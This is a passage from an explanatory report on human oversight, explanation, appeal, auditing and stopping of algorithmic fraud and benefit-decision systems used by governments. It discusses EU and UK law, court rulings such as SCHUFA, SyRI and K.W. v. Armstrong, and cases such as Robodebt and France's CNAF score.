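For the remaining files, the agency can measure how much the score influences reviewers by randomly showing some of them a high score and others a low score for the same file. If 60% order a visit after seeing the high score and 40% after seeing the low one, the score has changed the outcome in about one case out of five. This doesn't prove that reviewers were wrong to rely on the score, since they had reason to think it was informative. But if the figures were 90% and 10%, the score would determine the outcome in most of these cases,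 even though the agency had told staff to use their own judgment.

### What European rules require

Article 14 of the EU's AI Act requires providers to design high-risk systems so that people can oversee them effectively while they are in use. The Act's requirements for high-risk systems do not apply yet. Overseers must be able to understand the system's limits, interpret its results and stay aware of the tendency to over-rely on them. They must also be able to disregard or reverse a result and to stop the system. *Meaningful Human Intervention* (2025), a consultation draft from the Dutch data protection authority (Autoriteit Persoonsgegevens), describes oversight under Article 14 as protection against the negative effects of algorithmic decisions.

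Article 14 covers several of the conditions above, but it doesn't set a minimum review time or the share of errors reviewers must catch. Knowing about over-reliance also doesn't prevent it. Levitina (2024) argues in *Humans in automated decision-making under the GDPR and AI Act* that both laws don't adequately address the quality of oversight.

Under the GDPR, the question is usually whether a decision counts as solely automated despite a person's involvement. EU guidance from 2018 requires oversight to be more than "a token gesture" and reviewers to have the authority and competence to change the result. Green notes that some guidance also treats reviewers' very frequent agreement with an algorithm as a sign that the decisions are really automated. The rate of agreement is a poor test on its own, since reviewers could pass it by overruling the tool at random.

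Britain has written a similar idea into law. Under *Data protection and privacy*, a part of the Data (Use and Access) Act 2025, a decision is solely automated if there is "no meaningful human involvement". ICO's *What is ADM?* (2026), draft guidance from the British regulator, gives the example of a hospital whose software sorts patients by urgency. Using that result to decide who is treated first is automated decision-making if nobody is meaningfully involved in the decision, even though doctors treat the patients later. In November 2026, ICO's *AdTech 3.0* (2026) still described the regulator's guidance on the subject as forthcoming.

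Organizations may not realize that they are making automated decisions. According to Chambers' *What does the ICO's warning against automated decision making mean*, the ICO spoke to 30 employers about their recruitment software and concluded that many were probably relying on solely automated decisions. For example, a manager who interviews the five candidates shortlisted by the software has had no part in rejecting the other 200.

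EDPS sets a more demanding standard, though it does not present this as an interpretation of the law. It calls oversight meaningful when a person's active involvement improves the quality of the system's decisions. By that standard, a trained reviewer with plenty of time and full authority would not provide meaningful oversight if her changes made the decisions worse, and only a test could show whether they did.

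Regulators have begun to enforce existing rules. In August 2026 the Dutch data regulator fined the ride-hailing company Uber about €825 million over automated decisions about drivers, including account suspensions. *Dutch data regulator fines Uber nearly $1B over driver treatment, account suspensions* (Biçer, 2026) reports that Uber disputes the regulator's decision and says people are now involved.

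The authority has also questioned how the Dutch tax administration, the Belastingdienst, selects people for checks. In a letter of August 2025, Autoriteit Persoonsgegevens (2025) set out requirements for a plan, including that being selected as a risk should have significant effects on a person only after meaningful human intervention. The Belastingdienst summarized the authority's concern as being that this intervention did not always happen, or that the Belastingdienst could not yet prove that it did. Work instructions and a list of who approved each case would not be enough proof, because a reviewer can sign hundreds of files without correcting a single wrong result. Testing reviewers with planted errors would provide much better evidence.

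## Explaining a decision and letting people contest it

When a reviewer misses a mistake, the person it harms may be the only one left who can spot it. Her knowledge helps only if she can find out why the agency acted and reach someone willing to check.

The Commonwealth Ombudsman's *What if the computer is wrong?* (2025) describes a man who lost more than two months' income even though he had a lawyer and the right document. Mr D, who lived in Australia with his wife and two children, appealed to a tribunal after the Department of Home Affairs refused him a protection visa. The tribunal split the family's case between two of its divisions, although he had asked for a single hearing. Its General Division overturned the refusal and sent his application back to the department. Three months later, its Migration and Refugee Division said it had no jurisdiction over him because the General Division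 had already dealt with his case.

The department recorded that the tribunal had no jurisdiction but left out the reason. In October 2023 its software therefore treated him as never having made a valid appeal, and automatically canceled his bridging visa, the temporary permit he held while his case was open. The software was applying a rule to an incomplete record, not making a prediction, but a claimant with a wrong score would have much the same difficulty getting it corrected.

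Mr D's lawyer sent the department the tribunal's decision and asked for a new bridging visa. The department told him to apply again, then rejected the application, wrongly claiming that he had no open visa case. It rejected another because the cancellation hadn't been revoked, but that was only because the department hadn't checked its own files. By then he had been suspended from his job. When he complained, the department replied that it could not review a decision once it had been made, and that he should stop sending complaints about the matter.

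The department granted his third application but didn't apologize or tell him that he could seek compensation. When the Ombudsman asked about the compensation, the department answered that he hadn't applied for it. It later accepted all six of the Ombudsman's recommendations, which included an apology and a review of why the correction had taken so long.

### Three objections

Suppose an agency stops a woman's housing benefit after a model gives her a high fraud score. She could object that the data are wrong because they show a job she left last year. She could accept the data but say the model is wrong about her, because she changed address twice to escape a violent partner. Or she could say the law doesn't let the agency stop a benefit based on a score.

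| Objection | Her best evidence | Who can put it right |
|---|---|---|
| The data are wrong | A document, such as a letter from her old employer | Whoever keeps the record |
| The model is wrong about her | An account of her circumstances | An official with the power to reach a different result |
| The rule is unlawful | A legal argument | A court, or the agency's own lawyers and managers |

A good objection can fail when an agency directs people to the wrong process. Mr D had found a faulty record, but the department made him apply for new visas, and the staff who handled those applications didn't correct the record. Many people caught up in Robodebt searched for old payslips to challenge their debts, when their better objection was that the averaging itself was unlawful.

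An agency can defend a model's score and still be wrong about the claimant. If a model that works exactly as it should gives her a 70% probability of fraud, about 30 of every 100 people with that score are honest. She should be able to contest the decision by showing that she is entitled to the money, without having to find a fault in the model.

To win an appeal, a claimant has to learn that the agency used a prediction, get its reasons, correct the data, dispute the conclusion, reach someone who can change the result, and manage without the money in the meantime. If a quarter of the remaining people with a good case fail or give up at each of these six steps, only 18% succeed. When an agency cites its small number of successful appeals as evidence that its decisions are sound, that number may only reflect how hard it is to appeal.

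### When a score counts as a decision

Many people never learn that a model was involved in their case. When a model flags a British claimant's request for an advance, even the employee handling the request doesn't know about the flag. EU law requires organizations to tell people about automated decisions, but this duty depends on whether Article 22 of the GDPR covers the decision.

Article 22 applies to decisions that are based solely on automated processing and that have legal effects on a person or affect her similarly significantly. The Court of Justice of the EU's *OQ v Land Hessen* (2023), usually called the SCHUFA ruling, treats the article as a ban that applies even if nobody invokes it. The ban has exceptions for decisions that are necessary for a contract, that the person has explicitly consented to, or that a law authorizes with suitable safeguards. A welfare agency would normally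 need the legal authorization, since a benefit isn't a contract and someone who can't pay her rent can't freely refuse consent.

The case began when a lender refused a woman a loan after SCHUFA, a German credit agency, supplied negative information about her. SCHUFA gave her her score and outlined the method, but kept the factors and their weights secret. It also argued that it only supplied information and that its customers made the decisions.

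The Court of Justice held that producing the score was itself a decision if the bank "draws strongly" on it. According to the German court that referred the case, a low score almost always led banks to refuse the loan. The Court of Justice was concerned that there would be a gap in the law if only the bank's refusal counted as a decision, because SCHUFA wouldn't have to explain the score and the bank couldn't. As Michalsons notes, the Court of Justice left the German court to decide whether German law authorized the scoring. That law regulated the use of scores but perhaps not their production.

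#### A welfare score that officials nearly always follow

The ruling doesn't fully settle the case of the woman whose housing benefit stopped. The court was worried about an arrangement with three parties, in which one company refused the person and another knew the reasons. A benefits agency usually produces the score and makes the decision itself, so it can't claim that someone else has the explanation. An agency could therefore argue that Article 22 applies only to its final decision, which an official signed.

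That argument is weak. If a credit agency can't avoid the ban by having a bank refuse the loan, it would be strange to let a welfare office avoid it by having an employee take the final step. Law360's *Major EU AI Banking Ruling Will Reverberate Across Sectors* reads the judgment as covering lenders whose staff take part but follow the score almost every time. A court that agreed would probably treat the woman's score as a decision. The agency would then need a law that authorized the decision and guaranteed her at least the right to have a person intervene, give her side and challenge the result.

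She would have to prove how officials use the score, though. Verfassungsblog (2023) points out that the Court of Justice relied on the German court's description of what banks do. She should ask what share of flagged claims the agency stops, because the overall rate at which officials agree with the model can hide how much they rely on it. Suppose the model flags 100 of 1,000 claims in each of the agency's two offices. Officials in the north office stop 95 of the flagged claims and 45 of the other 900, while those in the south office stop 40 and 10. Officials agree with the model in 95% of cases in the north and 93% in the south, so the two offices appear to rely on it about equally. But a flagged claimant almost always loses her benefit in the north and usually keeps it in the south.

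A score that only selects her claim for a check is less likely to count. If her payments continue and she has to send in one payslip, the effect on her is probably too small. If selection means a suspended payment, as it did in the first Child Benefit rollout, the effect is large from the start. In that rollout, staff suspended payments before looking for other evidence, so an EU court might well call the airline match itself a decision. British courts, however, no longer have to follow new EU rulings.

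#### Proposals to change Article 22

The European Commission has proposed rewriting Article 22 in its Digital Omnibus, a package of changes to EU digital law. The digital rights group EDRi (2026) objected that this would move the article away from a prohibition with limited exceptions. In *The Digital Omnibus and EU data governance* (Vorniceanu, 2026), EDRi policy officer Itxaso Domínguez de Olazábal said that a company might be able to justify automation simply by building its service around it. This concern is mostly about contracts, so it matters more to borrowers than to benefit claimants.

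The proposal seems to have lost support among EU governments. EDRi's *Assessment of the first draft* (2026) reports that an early compromise draft in the Council, where those governments negotiate, dropped the change. The governments agreed their joint position on October 21 (Council of the EU, *Digital rulebook*, 2026). Summaries of it, including the Society for Computers & Law's *EU Council backs simpler data protection, cookie and cyber reporting rules*, list many amendments to the GDPR but none to Article 22. The Brussels Times' *New EU data rules promise simpler compliance but raise privacy concerns* reports that talks with the European Parliament will start once Parliament has its own position. Until the two agree on a text, the current article stays in force, and the change could still come back.

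Another amendment may affect claimants more. According to Lewis Silkin's *Digital Rulebook* (2026), the Council's text would let an organization treat a request for someone's own data as excessive if it can show "an abusive intention". The law firm's example is a person who sends many near-identical requests only to cause harm. The provision shouldn't cover a claimant who asks repeatedly because the agency keeps giving her useless answers, but she might have to argue that it doesn't.

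#### The British rules

The Data (Use and Access) Act 2025 has already replaced Britain's version of Article 22 with rules that generally allow significant decisions to be made without meaningful human involvement, as long as the organization provides safeguards. The organization must tell the person about the decision and let her comment on it, contest it and have a human intervene. Decisions based on sensitive data, such as health records, need her explicit consent or must meet stricter conditions about law and public interest.

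The difference is smaller for welfare than for business, because an EU country can also authorize automated benefit decisions by passing a law. But an EU claimant can ask to see that law, which must contain safeguards. A British claimant has to show that the human involvement in her case wasn't meaningful before she can use the new safeguards. The act helps her a little by making the use of profiling relevant to whether it was meaningful.

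### What counts as an explanation

In Austria a mobile phone company refused a woman known as CK a €10-a-month contract because the credit agency Dun & Bradstreet had rated her as not creditworthy in an automated assessment. The information the agency gave her afterward suggested that her credit was very good. An Austrian court ruled in October 2019 that Dun & Bradstreet had to explain the assessment properly or justify not doing so. The agency gave her nothing more, and the city of Vienna refused to enforce the ruling.

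In *Dun & Bradstreet Austria* (2025), the Court of Justice of the EU held that a person subject to an automated decision has a right to an explanation of "the procedure and principles actually applied" to her data. The explanation must let her understand which of her data the company used and how, so that she can challenge the result.

An expert appointed by the Vienna court had wanted Dun & Bradstreet to hand over the formula, the value it gave CK for each factor, and a list of other scores from the six months before and after hers. The Court of Justice suggested that it might be enough to explain how far different data would have changed the result. Neither a complex formula nor a detailed account of every step satisfies the right to an explanation by itself, because most people couldn't understand them. CK could check the data by using her separate right to a copy of them. If two profiles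 of her existed with opposite results, the company had to explain the difference.

For housing benefit, this could be a short letter. Suppose the agency investigates scores above 60 and the woman scored 72. She started at 35, a job in the tax records added 22, and two changes of address added 15. The letter should say that both facts raised her score, and that removing either one would have put her below the threshold, at 50 without the job or 57 without the moves. A letter that mentioned only the job would be true, but she might spend weeks getting proof from her old employer when she could have explained the moves in one phone call.

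The letter should also say what the official considered besides the score. If it says the official considered nothing else, the woman has good evidence that Article 22 applies. If the official relied on a neighbor's report, explaining only the score would leave out the main reason for the decision.

#### Decisions in which a person took part

The ruling doesn't help people when decisions about them fall outside Article 22, for instance because an official gave the case real thought. Article 86 of the EU's AI Act is meant to help them. It covers decisions based on a high-risk AI system's output, even if a person made them. High-risk systems include those that public authorities use to decide who is eligible for essential benefits. If such a decision significantly affects someone in a way they consider harmful to their health, safety or fundamental rights, they can ask for "clear and meaningful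 explanations" of the system's role and the main elements of the decision.

Article 86 applies only where EU law doesn't already give the claimant the same right, and other laws can make exceptions. It covers AI systems, so it probably doesn't cover a handwritten rule such as Robodebt's averaging. It also depends on the act's high-risk category, whose requirements don't apply yet, so a claimant would be unwise to rely on the article for now. It gives her an explanation but no new way to appeal.

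### Testing the formula in American courts

American law has no general equivalent of Article 22. People who challenge a government algorithm in the United States usually rely on the Constitution, which forbids a state to take someone's property without due process. A benefit that a person is legally entitled to counts as property, so the state must notify them of the decision and give them a fair chance to dispute it.

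In *K.W. v. Armstrong*, adults with developmental disabilities sued Idaho over a statistical formula that set their care budgets under Medicaid, the public health insurance for people on low incomes. The state first refused to reveal the formula, calling it a trade secret. Once the plaintiffs' experts could examine it, they found that the state had built it from a small and flawed set of records. No plaintiff could have discovered this from her own file, however well the state explained her budget. In 2016 a federal judge held that the formula was so unreliable that it violated due process.

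That same year Arkansas began using an algorithm, instead of nurses' judgment, to decide how many hours of home care people received. It cut Tammy Dobbs, who has cerebral palsy, from 56 hours a week to 32. During the lawsuits that followed, it emerged that the software mishandled cerebral palsy, and that this error had mostly lowered people's hours. The plaintiffs' lawyer, Kevin De Liban, has also described an assessor who recorded no foot problems for a client because the foot had been amputated, an answer the formula used as entered.

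But the Arkansas plaintiffs won their state case on other grounds. In 2018 a judge struck down the rule behind the algorithm because the state hadn't properly notified the public before adopting it. This was their most useful objection because it applied to everyone and didn't require them to prove how many hours any particular person needed.

In the third case, *Houston Federation of Teachers v. Houston Independent School District*, the district used software from the company SAS to estimate how much each teacher had improved her students' test scores, and could dismiss teachers with low results. SAS kept its method secret. The teachers' expert couldn't reproduce the estimates, and the district didn't check them.

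Correcting a mistake in one teacher's score was also nearly impossible. The software compared teachers with one another, so changing one score could alter all the others, and the district said that rerunning the analysis would cost too much. In 2017 a federal judge refused to dismiss the claim that this denied teachers due process, although he rejected their argument that the scores were too irrational to use. The district settled before trial and agreed not to fire teachers over scores the teachers couldn't verify. Other courts may therefore find the case persuasive, but it isn't a final ruling that such scores are unlawful.

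A right to correct data does little good if correcting one person's record means recalculating 10,000 other people's results. An agency that buys scores based on rankings should check that it can fix a single record before it signs the contract. For example, it could compare the person's corrected data with last year's fixed scale and leave everyone else's score alone until the next update.

### Someone who can change the result

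Mr D reached many officials, including some who could refuse a new application and others who could answer complaints, but for two months nobody used the power to undo the cancellation. By contrast, assessors for older Australians seeking home care know the case well, but the law doesn't let them change the funding level. An appeal should reach someone who has the file, the power to act, and the ability to correct the underlying record. Otherwise the agency's software may stop the benefit again after the agency restores it.

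Someone appealing the loss of a benefit may also have nothing else to live on. For this reason, the US Supreme Court in *Goldberg v. Kelly* (1970) required a hearing before a state stopped someone's welfare payments. In *Mathews v. Eldridge* (1976), it let the government stop disability benefits before holding a hearing. The court weighed the person's interest in the money, the risk of a mistake and the likely value of extra safeguards, and the cost to the government. It thought medical records made mistakes in disability cases less likely.

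A fraud score changes that calculation if it is often wrong. At least 59% of the British families in the first Child Benefit rollout turned out to be eligible, so a test like the one in *Mathews* would strongly favor asking families before stopping their money. Suppose 100 families appeal, each receives €900 a month, and an appeal takes three months. Paying them all during the appeals costs €270,000. If 59 win, the agency owed them €159,300 of that anyway, so it can lose at most €110,700. If it stops paying, those 59 families each go without €2,700 they were owed during the appeal.

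People with no case will also appeal if their payments continue during the appeal. The agency can limit this by deciding appeals quickly. Reclaiming the money from everyone who loses would also discourage hopeless appeals, but it would frighten honest people who have little paperwork, the people appeals are supposed to help.

### Reasons that help cheats

Agencies say that if they reveal how a fraud model works, people will learn to evade it. This risk is real, and it is greatest with the type of explanation the Court of Justice of the EU suggested. If an agency tells a claimant that she would have escaped investigation with an unexplained income of less than €200, she can keep it at €190 next time. A criminal gang could file 50 invented claims, compare the explanations and work out most of the model.

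Most useful reasons reveal much less than this. An honest claimant needs to know that the tax records show a job she has left. A claimant who is hiding that job learns only that the agency checks tax records, which he probably assumed. Some facts are also hard to fake, since nobody can easily change a former employer's payroll to lower a score. And if people respond to the model by reporting their income correctly, they are doing what the agency wants.

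Secrecy also harms honest claimants. If wrongly stopping a benefit does four times as much harm as wrongly paying one, as in the earlier example, giving reasons does no net harm as long as it lets through no more than four extra wrong claims for each extra honest person it helps. The true ratio will vary, but an agency that refuses to give reasons should at least estimate it.

As a sensible compromise, the agency could tell everyone which kinds of data the model uses, tell each person which facts counted against her, and keep the exact weights and thresholds private, though this might not always satisfy a court. The agency could also check a small random share of low-scoring claims, so that a cheat who had learned the threshold might still be caught.

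Courts have handled trade secrets in different ways. In the Dun & Bradstreet case, the Court of Justice held that a company claiming a trade secret must show the material to the regulator or a court, which then decides how much the person concerned may see. It ruled out a general exemption like Austria's, which normally denied people access to anything that would reveal a trade secret. The same procedure would suit an agency that wants secrecy to prevent fraud, although the ruling was about trade secrets and other people's data. The Houston judge thought SAS could keep its secret, but that a public body shouldn't use the scores to dismiss people if it couldn't offer them due process without access to the secret.

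The European method lets a useful model stay in service, but it depends on a judge or regulator with the time and skill to examine the model, and on a claimant who persists. CK fought for more than five years over a phone contract. For someone whose rent is due, the Houston approach is quicker, because the agency must either give her adequate reasons or find evidence it can show her.

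## Auditing, challenging and stopping a whole system

A successful appeal usually corrects one decision and leaves the software that produced it running. Suppose a faulty formula wrongly cuts the benefits of 5,000 people. If 2% appeal and 50 tribunal members share the 100 cases equally, each member sees two. A member may correct both and still think they were isolated mistakes. Someone who compared all 100 files would probably notice the faulty formula, but most appeal systems don't assign anyone to do this.

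An agency can also keep a pattern of errors from becoming public. During Robodebt, the department lost many cases at the first level of the Australian tribunal, which didn't publish its decisions. It didn't appeal to the second level, whose decisions were public. When Madeleine Masterton challenged her debt in the Federal Court in 2019, the department recalculated it as zero, so the court never ruled on income averaging in her case. The department went on sending demands to other people.

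### Assessing a system before launch

An impact assessment requires an agency to write down whom a system could harm, and how the agency will prevent that harm, before anyone uses the system. Canada's Directive on Automated Decision-Making, which took effect in 2019, requires one for federal systems that make or help to make administrative decisions about people. Officials answer questions such as how long a decision's effects last and whether anyone can reverse them. Their answers produce a risk score that places the system at one of four levels. At the top two levels, which cover scores above 50%, a person must make the final decision. The agency must publish the results of the assessment.

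Precautions can lower a system's level. If an agency earns at least 80% of the points available for measures such as consultation and data testing, the questionnaire deducts 15% from the system's risk score. A system that started at 55% would then drop to the second level, where software may decide alone. Rewarding precautions is reasonable, but the agency earns the points by describing its own procedures, so a well-documented system can qualify for the deduction without being any more accurate.

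Compliance with the directive is hard to judge. In April 2024, Joanna Redden of Western University in Ontario published a register of about 300 automated tools, nearly all of them in Canadian federal bodies. The government had published 18 impact assessments by then. Many of the tools probably didn't need an assessment, since the directive leaves out older systems and those that play no part in decisions about people, but outsiders couldn't tell which.

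Article 27 of the EU's AI Act will require public bodies to assess most high-risk systems before first using them. They must describe how and how often they will use the system, which groups it could harm and how, how people will oversee it, and what will happen if something goes wrong. They must send the results to a regulator but don't need its approval. The article sets no maximum error rate. Amsterdam examined Smart Check more thoroughly than this before its pilot, but found out only through the pilot that the model didn't work.

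#### Which systems the AI Act covers

The act's high-risk list includes AI that public authorities use to decide who is eligible for essential benefits and services, or to grant, reduce, withdraw or reclaim them. It also includes software that assesses emergency calls, sets the order in which police, fire or ambulance crews respond to them, or triages emergency patients.

A model that only picks claims for checking is harder to classify, because an agency could argue that the model doesn't evaluate eligibility. The act exempts some systems that only do preparatory work, but never those that profile people, so the exemption wouldn't cover a fraud score. The agency would have to show that its model falls outside the benefits category, which would be difficult if a high score stopped someone's payments.

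Hazard forecasting is not on the list, so a model that predicts a river's height isn't high-risk merely because lives depend on it. It could become high-risk as a safety component of critical infrastructure, for example if it automatically closed a road tunnel, but Article 27 exempts that category. These duties would therefore probably not apply to Dublin's flood system, which advises council staff, though they would apply to software that ranked emergency calls from the flooded streets. The gap matters most for systems that outsiders can't easily check, such as Google's earthquake alerts.

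The high-risk duties were due to start in August 2026. According to The National Law Review's *EU Digital Omnibus on AI Enters Into Force* (2026), the EU moved them to December 2, 2027, for uses such as benefits and emergency calls, and to August 2, 2028, for AI in regulated products such as medical devices.

### American federal rules

The main rules for US federal agencies come from M-25-21, a memo the White House's Office of Management and Budget issued in April 2025. They apply to "high-impact" AI, whose output is a principal basis for decisions or actions with significant effects on matters such as civil rights, access to public services or safety. Because the definition includes safety, it could cover a federal hazard warning that the EU's list leaves out.

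An agency must test such a system before using it, assess its impact, monitor it, train the staff who operate it, and give people a way to appeal. Agencies had until April 2026 to comply, and after that date they must stop using any system that doesn't meet these requirements. An agency's chief AI officer can waive a requirement in writing if meeting it would increase risk or seriously impede the agency's work.

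The memo binds only federal agencies, so it would not have applied to Michigan's MiDAS or the home care formulas in Idaho and Arkansas, which were all state systems.

### Public registers

People can't challenge a system they have never heard of. The Dutch government opened a national register of algorithms in December 2022, at first without a legal duty to publish. A public entry can still mislead, as Amsterdam's entry for Smart Check does.

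British central government departments have to publish records of the algorithms they use. Computer Weekly's *UK government lacks ambition to fight tax fraud, says PAC* (2026) counted 125 records in March 2026, up from 33 a year earlier. Eleven of the 125 mentioned fraud. Parliament's Public Accounts Committee reported that the responsible department had admitted some expected records were missing. The committee wants fuller disclosure that doesn't give criminals information they could exploit. Nobody has published how many systems should have records, so the count can't show what share of departments' algorithms the public can see.

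In October 2025, Australia's Information Commissioner got closer to measuring this by reviewing 23 agencies that the law allows to automate decisions. Mondaq's *Automated decision‑making and public reporting* reports that only four of them (17%) disclosed using automated decisions in the information they must publish about their operations. Another 39% mentioned automation without confirming that they used it, and 43% didn't mention it. Some of the agencies that didn't mention it may not automate decisions, even though the law allows them to. But none of the 23 had published a policy on the subject.

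### Audits, ombudsmen and inquiries

An outside auditor can check whether a system works as the agency claims. In 2022 the Netherlands Court of Audit examined nine government algorithms and found that only three met all its basic requirements. This shows that auditors find faults that agencies have missed or tolerated. The court didn't choose the nine at random, so their failure rate can't be taken as the rate for Dutch government as a whole.

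Audits tend to come late. HMRC had already redesigned its Child Benefit checks when the National Audit Office published its findings. But the auditors established how many families' payments HMRC had wrongly suspended and which decisions had caused the suspensions, which complaints and press reports could not have done reliably.

Ombudsmen can start from a few complaints and then examine the whole system, as Australia's Commonwealth Ombudsman did with aged care. But they can usually only recommend changes, and they depend on what officials tell them. The Commonwealth Ombudsman investigated Robodebt in 2017 without finding that it was unlawful. A royal commission into the scheme, which could compel witnesses to testify, later found that officials had misled the Ombudsman. However, the commission began work in 2022, almost three years after the scheme stopped.

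### The SyRI judgment

A lawsuit can stop a system for everyone by challenging the law that authorizes it. Dutch campaigners did this with System Risk Indication (SyRI), which the government used to look for benefit, tax and labor fraud. The law allowed the government to link 17 categories of data from different public bodies, including work, fines, taxes, property, housing, education, pensions, debts, benefits, and whether someone had health insurance.

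A central office replaced names with codes, linked the files and compared them with a risk model. It then restored the identities of the people who matched, and the labor inspectorate analyzed their records further. If the records still looked suspicious, the inspectorate filed a risk report, which could lead to an investigation but wasn't itself a penalty.

The Hague District Court found in *SyRI legislation in breach of European Convention on Human Rights* (2020) that the law violated Article 8 of the convention, which protects private life. A government may interfere with private life only if the law permits it and the interference is necessary in a democratic society for an aim such as preventing fraud. The court accepted that fighting fraud was a legitimate aim and that the state could use new technology for it, but held that a state using such technology has a special responsibility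 to balance its use fairly against privacy.

SyRI failed in court because nobody outside the government could check whether it struck a fair balance between fighting fraud and protecting privacy. The state kept the risk model and its indicators secret, even from the court, and the law didn't require it to tell people that it had processed their data. The government had used SyRI only in what it called problem districts. The court saw a danger that the system would connect poverty or a migrant background with fraud, and couldn't rule this out without seeing the model.

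The court did not find that SyRI had actually discriminated against anyone, and it did not measure how often the system was wrong. It thought a risk report significantly affected a person but left open whether the report was an automated decision under Article 22 of the GDPR. It did not forbid governments to link data or score people for fraud, so a court might uphold a law with better safeguards.

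The court declared the provisions behind SyRI not binding, according to the headnote to a Dutch commentary by Dommering (2020). *Briefly Noted* (2020), a summary from the American Society of International Law, describes the outcome less precisely as an order to stop using SyRI. The state didn't appeal. The judgment didn't apply to the tax authority's childcare benefits model because that was a separate system under different rules.

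The campaigners won because the model was secret, so they didn't have to prove it was biased. But a government can respond to such a ruling by publishing its model, and the two sides would then still have to argue about bias.

### The French family benefits score

France is now having that argument about the scores calculated by CNAF, the national family benefits fund. The digital rights group La Quadrature du Net leads the legal challenge, and its *CNAF's discriminatory scoring algorithm* (2026) reports that CNAF analyzes data on more than 32 million people and calculates more than 13 million scores each month. The model looks for families likely to have been overpaid by more than €600 over six months, and a member of staff decides whether to check them. Clubic's *La CAF révèle enfin comment fonctionne l'algorithme qui déclenche les contrôles* (2026) reports that the model accounted for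 less than 1% of CNAF's 31.5 million checks in 2024. That could still mean up to 315,000 checks, each of which can involve a home visit or questions to neighbors.

The campaigners needed years to get the evidence. In Viva Magazine's *La Quadrature du Net dénonce l'algorithme de la CNAF*, La Quadrature du Net's lawyer Bastien Le Querrec explains that CNAF refused to release its code, saying this would help fraudsters. In December 2022 the commission that advises on access to official documents accepted that argument for the current version but said CNAF had to release older ones. CNAF handed over two, with some criteria blacked out. The group ran simulations and found that a household's score rose as it showed more signs of hardship.

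Fifteen organizations took the case to the Conseil d'État, France's highest administrative court, in October 2024. They argue that the scoring breaks data protection law and discriminates against poor people. A year later the Défenseur des droits, the French ombudsman, sent the court an opinion. The ombudsman found that a presumption of indirect discrimination seemed to be established, according to Génération-NT's *L'algorithme de la CAF est désormais dans le viseur de 25 organisations*. Indirect discrimination occurs when a rule that looks neutral puts a protected group at a disadvantage without enough justification.

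CNAF introduced a new model in January 2026 and published its code, and ten more organizations joined the case. The new model still gives higher scores to people who receive RSA, the minimum income benefit, or *prime d'activité*, a supplement for low-paid workers. CNAF says mistakes are more common with these benefits because it recalculates them every quarter from income that claimants declare (Clubic, *Oui, la CAF a ouvert son algorithme, mais la transparence s'arrête là*, 2026). This is plausible, and leaving these benefits out would probably make the model worse at finding overpayments.

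But that explanation should be getting weaker, because the quarterly declarations have been pre-filled since March 2025, which ought to prevent many mistakes. CNAF runs separate models for the periods before and after this change. If receiving RSA predicts errors much less strongly in the newer period, CNAF will have less reason to keep it as a risk factor. Even if the link remains strong, the court must decide whether better detection justifies checking poor families more often.

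The model also leaves out underpayments. CNAF's ethics committee asked about this and, according to the minutes (CNAF (2025)), was told that claimants or the benefits offices eventually correct 90% of underpayments but only 40% of overpayments. Out of 1,000 errors of each kind, 600 overpayments and 100 underpayments would remain. That is a fair reason to look for overpayments first, but not for never looking for the 100 families who are short of money. A second model that found those families would be easier to defend in court.

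Outsiders can use the published code to calculate how the model would score a hypothetical family, but they can't check how CNAF arrived at the weights because it hasn't released the training data. The change of model also complicates the lawsuit. In January, the claimants asked CNAF for the 2018 version, which was in use when it made the decision they are challenging. La Quadrature du Net (2026) told the court in February that CNAF had not replied. The case was still pending then, and a hearing was expected in the spring. The claimants want the Conseil d'État to refer the case to the Court of Justice of the EU, whose answer would guide courts in every member state.

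### Australia's promised law

In July 2023 the Robodebt royal commission recommended a consistent legal framework for automated government decisions and a body to audit them. The government said it would consider both, according to iTnews' *Gov considers automated decision-making laws*. The Attorney-General's Department's *Use of automated decision-making by government* (2024) found 46 instances of legislation that already authorized such decisions, only some of which had safeguards. Public consultation ended in January 2025, and that August the department's *Automated Decision-Making Reform* (2025) described the framework as still under consideration. In July 2026 the government put the Attorney-General in charge of developing the framework.

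The Office of Parliamentary Counsel's *Instructor Guidance Note* (2026) now tells officials who prepare bills that a system needs express legislative authority to make a decision under an act. This should make it harder to start another scheme with no legal basis, but it doesn't stop Parliament from granting that authority too freely. iTnews' *Feds move to regulate automated decision-making* describes a disability insurance bill that would let computers make "evaluative determinations", including discretionary ones. Ed Santow, a former human rights commissioner, objects that these decisions would be harder to challenge.

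On September 7, 2026, the independent MP Kate Chaney introduced a bill to carry out the royal commission's recommendations, according to The Medical Republic's *No more Robodebt* (2026). The bill would require risk assessments and explanations, and would generally bar agencies from automating discretionary judgments. The parliamentary tracker OPAX's *Automated Decision-Making (Safeguards and Transparency) Bill 2026* (2026) lists no progress since then.

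### What to monitor after launch

Agencies can find most faults sooner than courts or auditors if they collect the right figures. Complaints are usually the first sign, because they arrive within days, while investigations take months. An agency should count complaints per 1,000 people affected, since the total rises with the number of cases, and sort them by cause. If 30 of the first 40 callers say they came home by ferry, the agency has found a gap in its travel data.

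Overturned decisions are a slower but more reliable sign of faults in the system. Someone should review the reasons for all of them together and report any recurring fault to the people who run the software. Since few people appeal, the agency should also recheck a random sample of decisions that nobody appealed.

*Drift* is a change in the data or in people's circumstances that makes a model less accurate. A sudden change in the scores is an early sign. If the share of claims above the threshold jumps from 5% to 9% in a week, a database may have started returning zeros, as one did in Allegheny County. Slow drift is harder to see and requires regular checks of both flagged and unflagged claims.

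The agency also has to look for errors by group. If a group accounts for 4% of flagged claims, a random sample of 200 will include only about eight of its claims, too few to estimate its error rate reliably. The agency should draw a separate, larger sample from each group it has reason to worry about.

### Deciding in advance when to stop

An agency that has promised savings will find reasons to continue when the results are poor, so it should set a stopping rule before launch. For example, if 30% of the claims flagged in the pilot contained errors, the agency could commit to thoroughly checking 200 randomly chosen flagged claims each month after launch, and to stop using the model if fewer than 40 (20%) contain errors.

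If the model's precision is still 30%, this rule has less than a 1% chance of being triggered within a year. If precision has fallen to 15%, the rule has about a 97% chance of being triggered in the first month. But with a smaller sample of 50 claims a month and a limit of ten, a model that is still as good as it was in the pilot would have a 39% chance of triggering the rule within a year, and managers would soon learn to ignore it.

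Precision also falls when the base rate falls, and a random sample of all claims would show whether the base rate had fallen. If it had, the agency might restart the model with a higher threshold, but it shouldn't keep using the model unchanged.

Starting small limits the harm done before anyone notices a problem. If a system wrongly suspends payments to 800 people a week and the agency takes ten weeks to find out, 8,000 people lose money. At a tenth of that rate, 800 people would. The official who can stop the system should not also be responsible for delivering the savings, and restarting it should require written reasons and evidence that the fault is gone.

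The agency must also plan what will replace the system. It can usually stop a fraud model at once and have staff check randomly selected claims in the meantime. Switching off earthquake alerts would leave everyone without a warning, so a few false alarms seldom justify it. The operator should instead have a stricter setting ready, such as one that requires readings from stations that don't share a communications link before it issues an alert.

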